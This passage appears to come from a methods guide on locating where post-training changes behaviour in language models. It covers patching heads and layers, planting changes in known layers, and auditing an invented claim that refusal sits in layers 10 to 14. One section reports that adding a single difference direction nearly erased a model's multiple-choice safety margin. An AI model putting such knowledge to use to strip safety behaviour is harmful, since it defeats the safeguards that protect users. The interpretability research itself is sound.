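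The random control was weaker. On the multiple-choice questions, the chosen heads raised the margin in favor of safe answers by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random components. But the random set came from the whole network and was not tested on written answers. Random heads from layers 12 to 19 would have made a fairer comparison. The chosen heads also raised the margin on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random set, so their effect was not confined to medicine.

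The experiment did not test the reverse, whether copying the 17 heads' activations into the original model is enough to make it harmful. It did add a single direction, computed from the difference between the models, to the original model. This cut the multiple-choice safety margin from 25.1 to −0.2 logits, while a random direction of the same size left it at 19.9. By this measure, the direction had almost completely installed the behavior. The written answers showed little sign of it, with 9 of 15 still safe, compared with 12 for the random direction.

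The result also doesn't show where training changed the weights. The components whose weights changed most were not those that affected behavior most (the rank correlation was −0.167), and the heads may pass on a change made elsewhere. The method also worked on a Llama model. With 14 components patched, 19 of 30 answers were safe, compared with 3 before patching and 24 for the original model. But this required adjusting a limit in the search, and each architecture had only one training run.

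### A carry variable that patching could not isolate

In November 2026, Dalton looked for the carry in column addition inside the SFT and final versions of Olmo-3-7B. Probes on the last prompt token identified whether a column received a carry with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common answer, so the information was at least partly present. To test whether the models used it, Dalton swapped states between problems with opposite carries, within and across the two versions.

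Dalton first tried 93 settings, combining 31 layer boundaries with three lengths of text, on 16 problems. The best setting, at layer 27, then failed on 64 new problems. It slightly lowered the score for the expected digit, by 0.006 nats in the SFT model and 0.016 in the final model, and never produced the complete expected answer. With so many settings and so few problems, some settings will probably look promising by luck. Reporting only the first 16 problems could have led to a false claim about layer 27.

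Other interventions also did poorly. Pushing the state along the probe's direction worked no better than pushing it equally far in random directions. Dalton also trained a method to find which part of the state to swap. It selected about half of the 4,096 dimensions, but swapping them produced the expected answer in only 1.6% of held-out cases for the SFT model and 12.5% for the final model.

The models may still have a carry variable despite these failures. The information could be spread over more tokens and layers, or encoded in a way that the interventions could not separate. The choice of inputs may matter too. In the exploratory sample of 15 pairs, where the models had written their own reasoning, the patches at layers 27 and 28 did favor the expected digit, by 0.21 to 0.38 nats. Overall, these interventions did not reliably isolate a carry variable, and they gave no sign that training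 after SFT had changed how the model encodes it.

### Other seeds and other behaviors

A result from one training run may depend on its random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples. Researchers who can repeat the training should locate the behavior separately in each run. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* planned its comparisons in advance and compared regions within the same seed, which removes some of the variation between runs. Researchers who can't retrain a released model should limit their claim to that model.

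The last check is what else the patch changes, since a hybrid model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copying all the MLP weights into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B made it refuse 61 of 100 harmful prompts, but also 33 of 100 harmless ones. When only layers 8 to 11 were copied, it refused 13 harmful prompts and 1 harmless one. The smaller patch is much more selective but transfers much less of the behavior.

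### Planting a change in known layers

These checks test a claim about a particular model. Researchers can also test the localization methods themselves by planting a change at a known place and seeing which methods find it. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) introduces two benchmarks for this purpose.

In the first, they trained a model to memorize a definition it had not seen before, such as that of a new virus variant, while updating only a small random set of MLP neurons. Each localization method then ranked the neurons and was scored on the share of updated neurons it found. In Pythia-6.9B, with 0.1% of neurons updated, ranking neurons by activation strength found 34% of them in the top 0.1%. The best method, which learns what neurons can be switched off without losing the definition, found 46% in its top 0.1% and 82% in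 its top 0.5%. Random guessing would find 0.1% and 0.5%.

Testing one neuron at a time found 14% of the planted neurons in GPT2-XL, compared with 48% for the best method, which evaluates many neurons together. Patching studies that score components individually may have the same weakness.

The second benchmark uses text that the model memorized in pretraining, and nobody knows where in the model that text is stored. Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons each method selected and checked whether the model forgot that text but remembered others. Unlike training an edit, switching neurons off can't create a new solution in a convenient place. Switching off the top 0.5% of neurons selected by the best method lowered Pythia-6.9B's accuracy by 58 percentage points on the target text and by 15 points on other memorized texts. The two benchmarks ranked the methods consistently.

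Neither benchmark tests whether a method finds the right depth. The planted neurons were spread over all layers, and in the main results each method had to choose the same number in every layer. To adapt the first benchmark to post-training, a researcher could train a behavior such as refusal into layers 10 to 14 only. The measures should then give different results:

| Measure | Expected result if only layers 10 to 14 changed |
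|---|---|
| Weight difference | Nonzero only in layers 10 to 14 |
| CKA or cosine similarity | Exactly 1 through layer 9, then usually lower through to the output |
| Local measure on shared inputs | Nonzero only in layers 10 to 14 |
| Whole-state activation patching | Recovery of 0 through layer 9 and 1 from layer 14 on |
| Activation patching of single heads | May also name later heads that pass on the signal |
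| Weight patching | Nonzero only for components in layers 10 to 14 |

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) confirms the pattern for internal states in four models, using LoRA adapters trained in known windows of layers. Before the window, the states were identical to the original model's, and from the window on they differed at every layer. A similarity profile can therefore show where the planted change begins but not where it ends. Researchers should repeat the test with windows at several depths, because a measure that always points to late layers will look accurate whenever the planted change is late.

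Subtracting the weights passes this test automatically, because every other layer is frozen. A harder version also trains the whole model on unrelated text so that every layer changes, as Boglioni and colleagues did in their unlearning benchmark. They also explain that another localization method can't supply the right answer for such a test, because the score would show only that the two methods agree, and both could be wrong.

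Even a perfect planted test shows only where the weights changed. In the ten-layer "French" example, the planted location would be layer 2. The test would mark a method wrong for naming the head in layer 5, although the signal passes through it. The planted location also doesn't show where to intervene. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) planted facts in known sets of parameters in Qwen2.5-7B, and its method identified the right set in 17 of 18 test pairs. But when the paper tried to make the model forget 36 facts, the set that held the fact was the better one to change for only 17 of them.

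Planting may also produce an unnatural solution, since training confined to layers 10 to 14 has to use those layers even if unrestricted training would have used others. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the planted weights may do nothing. They found a larger share of the planted neurons when they had planted fewer, possibly because each neuron then had to contribute more.

### Auditing "refusal lives in layers 10 to 14"

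Suppose a paper makes this claim about a 32-layer model (all numbers are invented). On 200 held-out harmful requests, the base model refuses 5% and the tuned model refuses 90%, a gap of 85 percentage points. The researchers chose layers 10 to 14 using a separate set of prompts.

| Test | Invented result | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and similarity profiles | Relative weight change of about 2% in every layer; debiased CKA falls only after layer 28 | Neither supports nor refutes it |
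| Whole-state activation patching | Recovery of 0.08 after layer 9, 0.75 after layer 14 and 0.99 after layer 32 | Supports it |
| Tuned layers 10–14 in the base model | 56% refusals, a recovery of 0.60 | Supports it, but leaves 40% of the gap |
| Base layers 10–14 in the tuned model | 22% refusals, which removes 0.80 of the gap | Supports it |
| Random sets of five other layers in the base model, matched for weight change | Median recovery of 0.11, highest 0.29 | Supports it |
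| Smallest set found that recovers 80% | Nine layers, 8–16, with 0.82; random sets of nine have a median of 0.22 | Narrows it, because five layers are not enough |
| Harmful requests disguised as fiction | Base 5%, tuned 80%, base with tuned layers 10–14 20%, a recovery of 0.20 | Narrows it to direct requests |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Base refuses 2%, tuned 8%, base with tuned layers 10–14 6% | Supports it, because the patch doesn't cause general refusal |
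| Five training seeds | Recovery of 0.60, 0.64, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.18 | Narrows it, because one run relies on other layers |

The late drop in CKA is consistent with the claim about layers 10 to 14, because a change there can produce differences all the way to the output. A result of 0.55 for random sets of five layers would be a serious objection, because layers 10 to 14 would then be hardly better than any others. It would also be a serious objection if the patched model refused half of the harmless requests, or if recovery fell from 0.60 on the search prompts to 0.10 on new ones.

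If the two directions of patching disagreed, the claim would need rewording. Suppose putting the tuned layers 10 to 14 into the base model did nothing, but restoring the base layers in the tuned model removed most refusals. Those layers would then be necessary but would depend on changes elsewhere. If instead the tuned layers made the base model refuse, but the tuned model kept refusing without them, they would be sufficient, but other parts of the tuned model could also produce refusals.

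The results in the table support this version of the claim: "In this model pair, copying the tuned weights of layers 10 to 14 into the base model closes about 60% of the gap in refusals of direct harmful requests, compared with 11% for a typical set of five other layers. Restoring the base weights of layers 10 to 14 in the tuned model removes about 80% of the gap. Four of five training runs gave similar results when we copied in the tuned layers."
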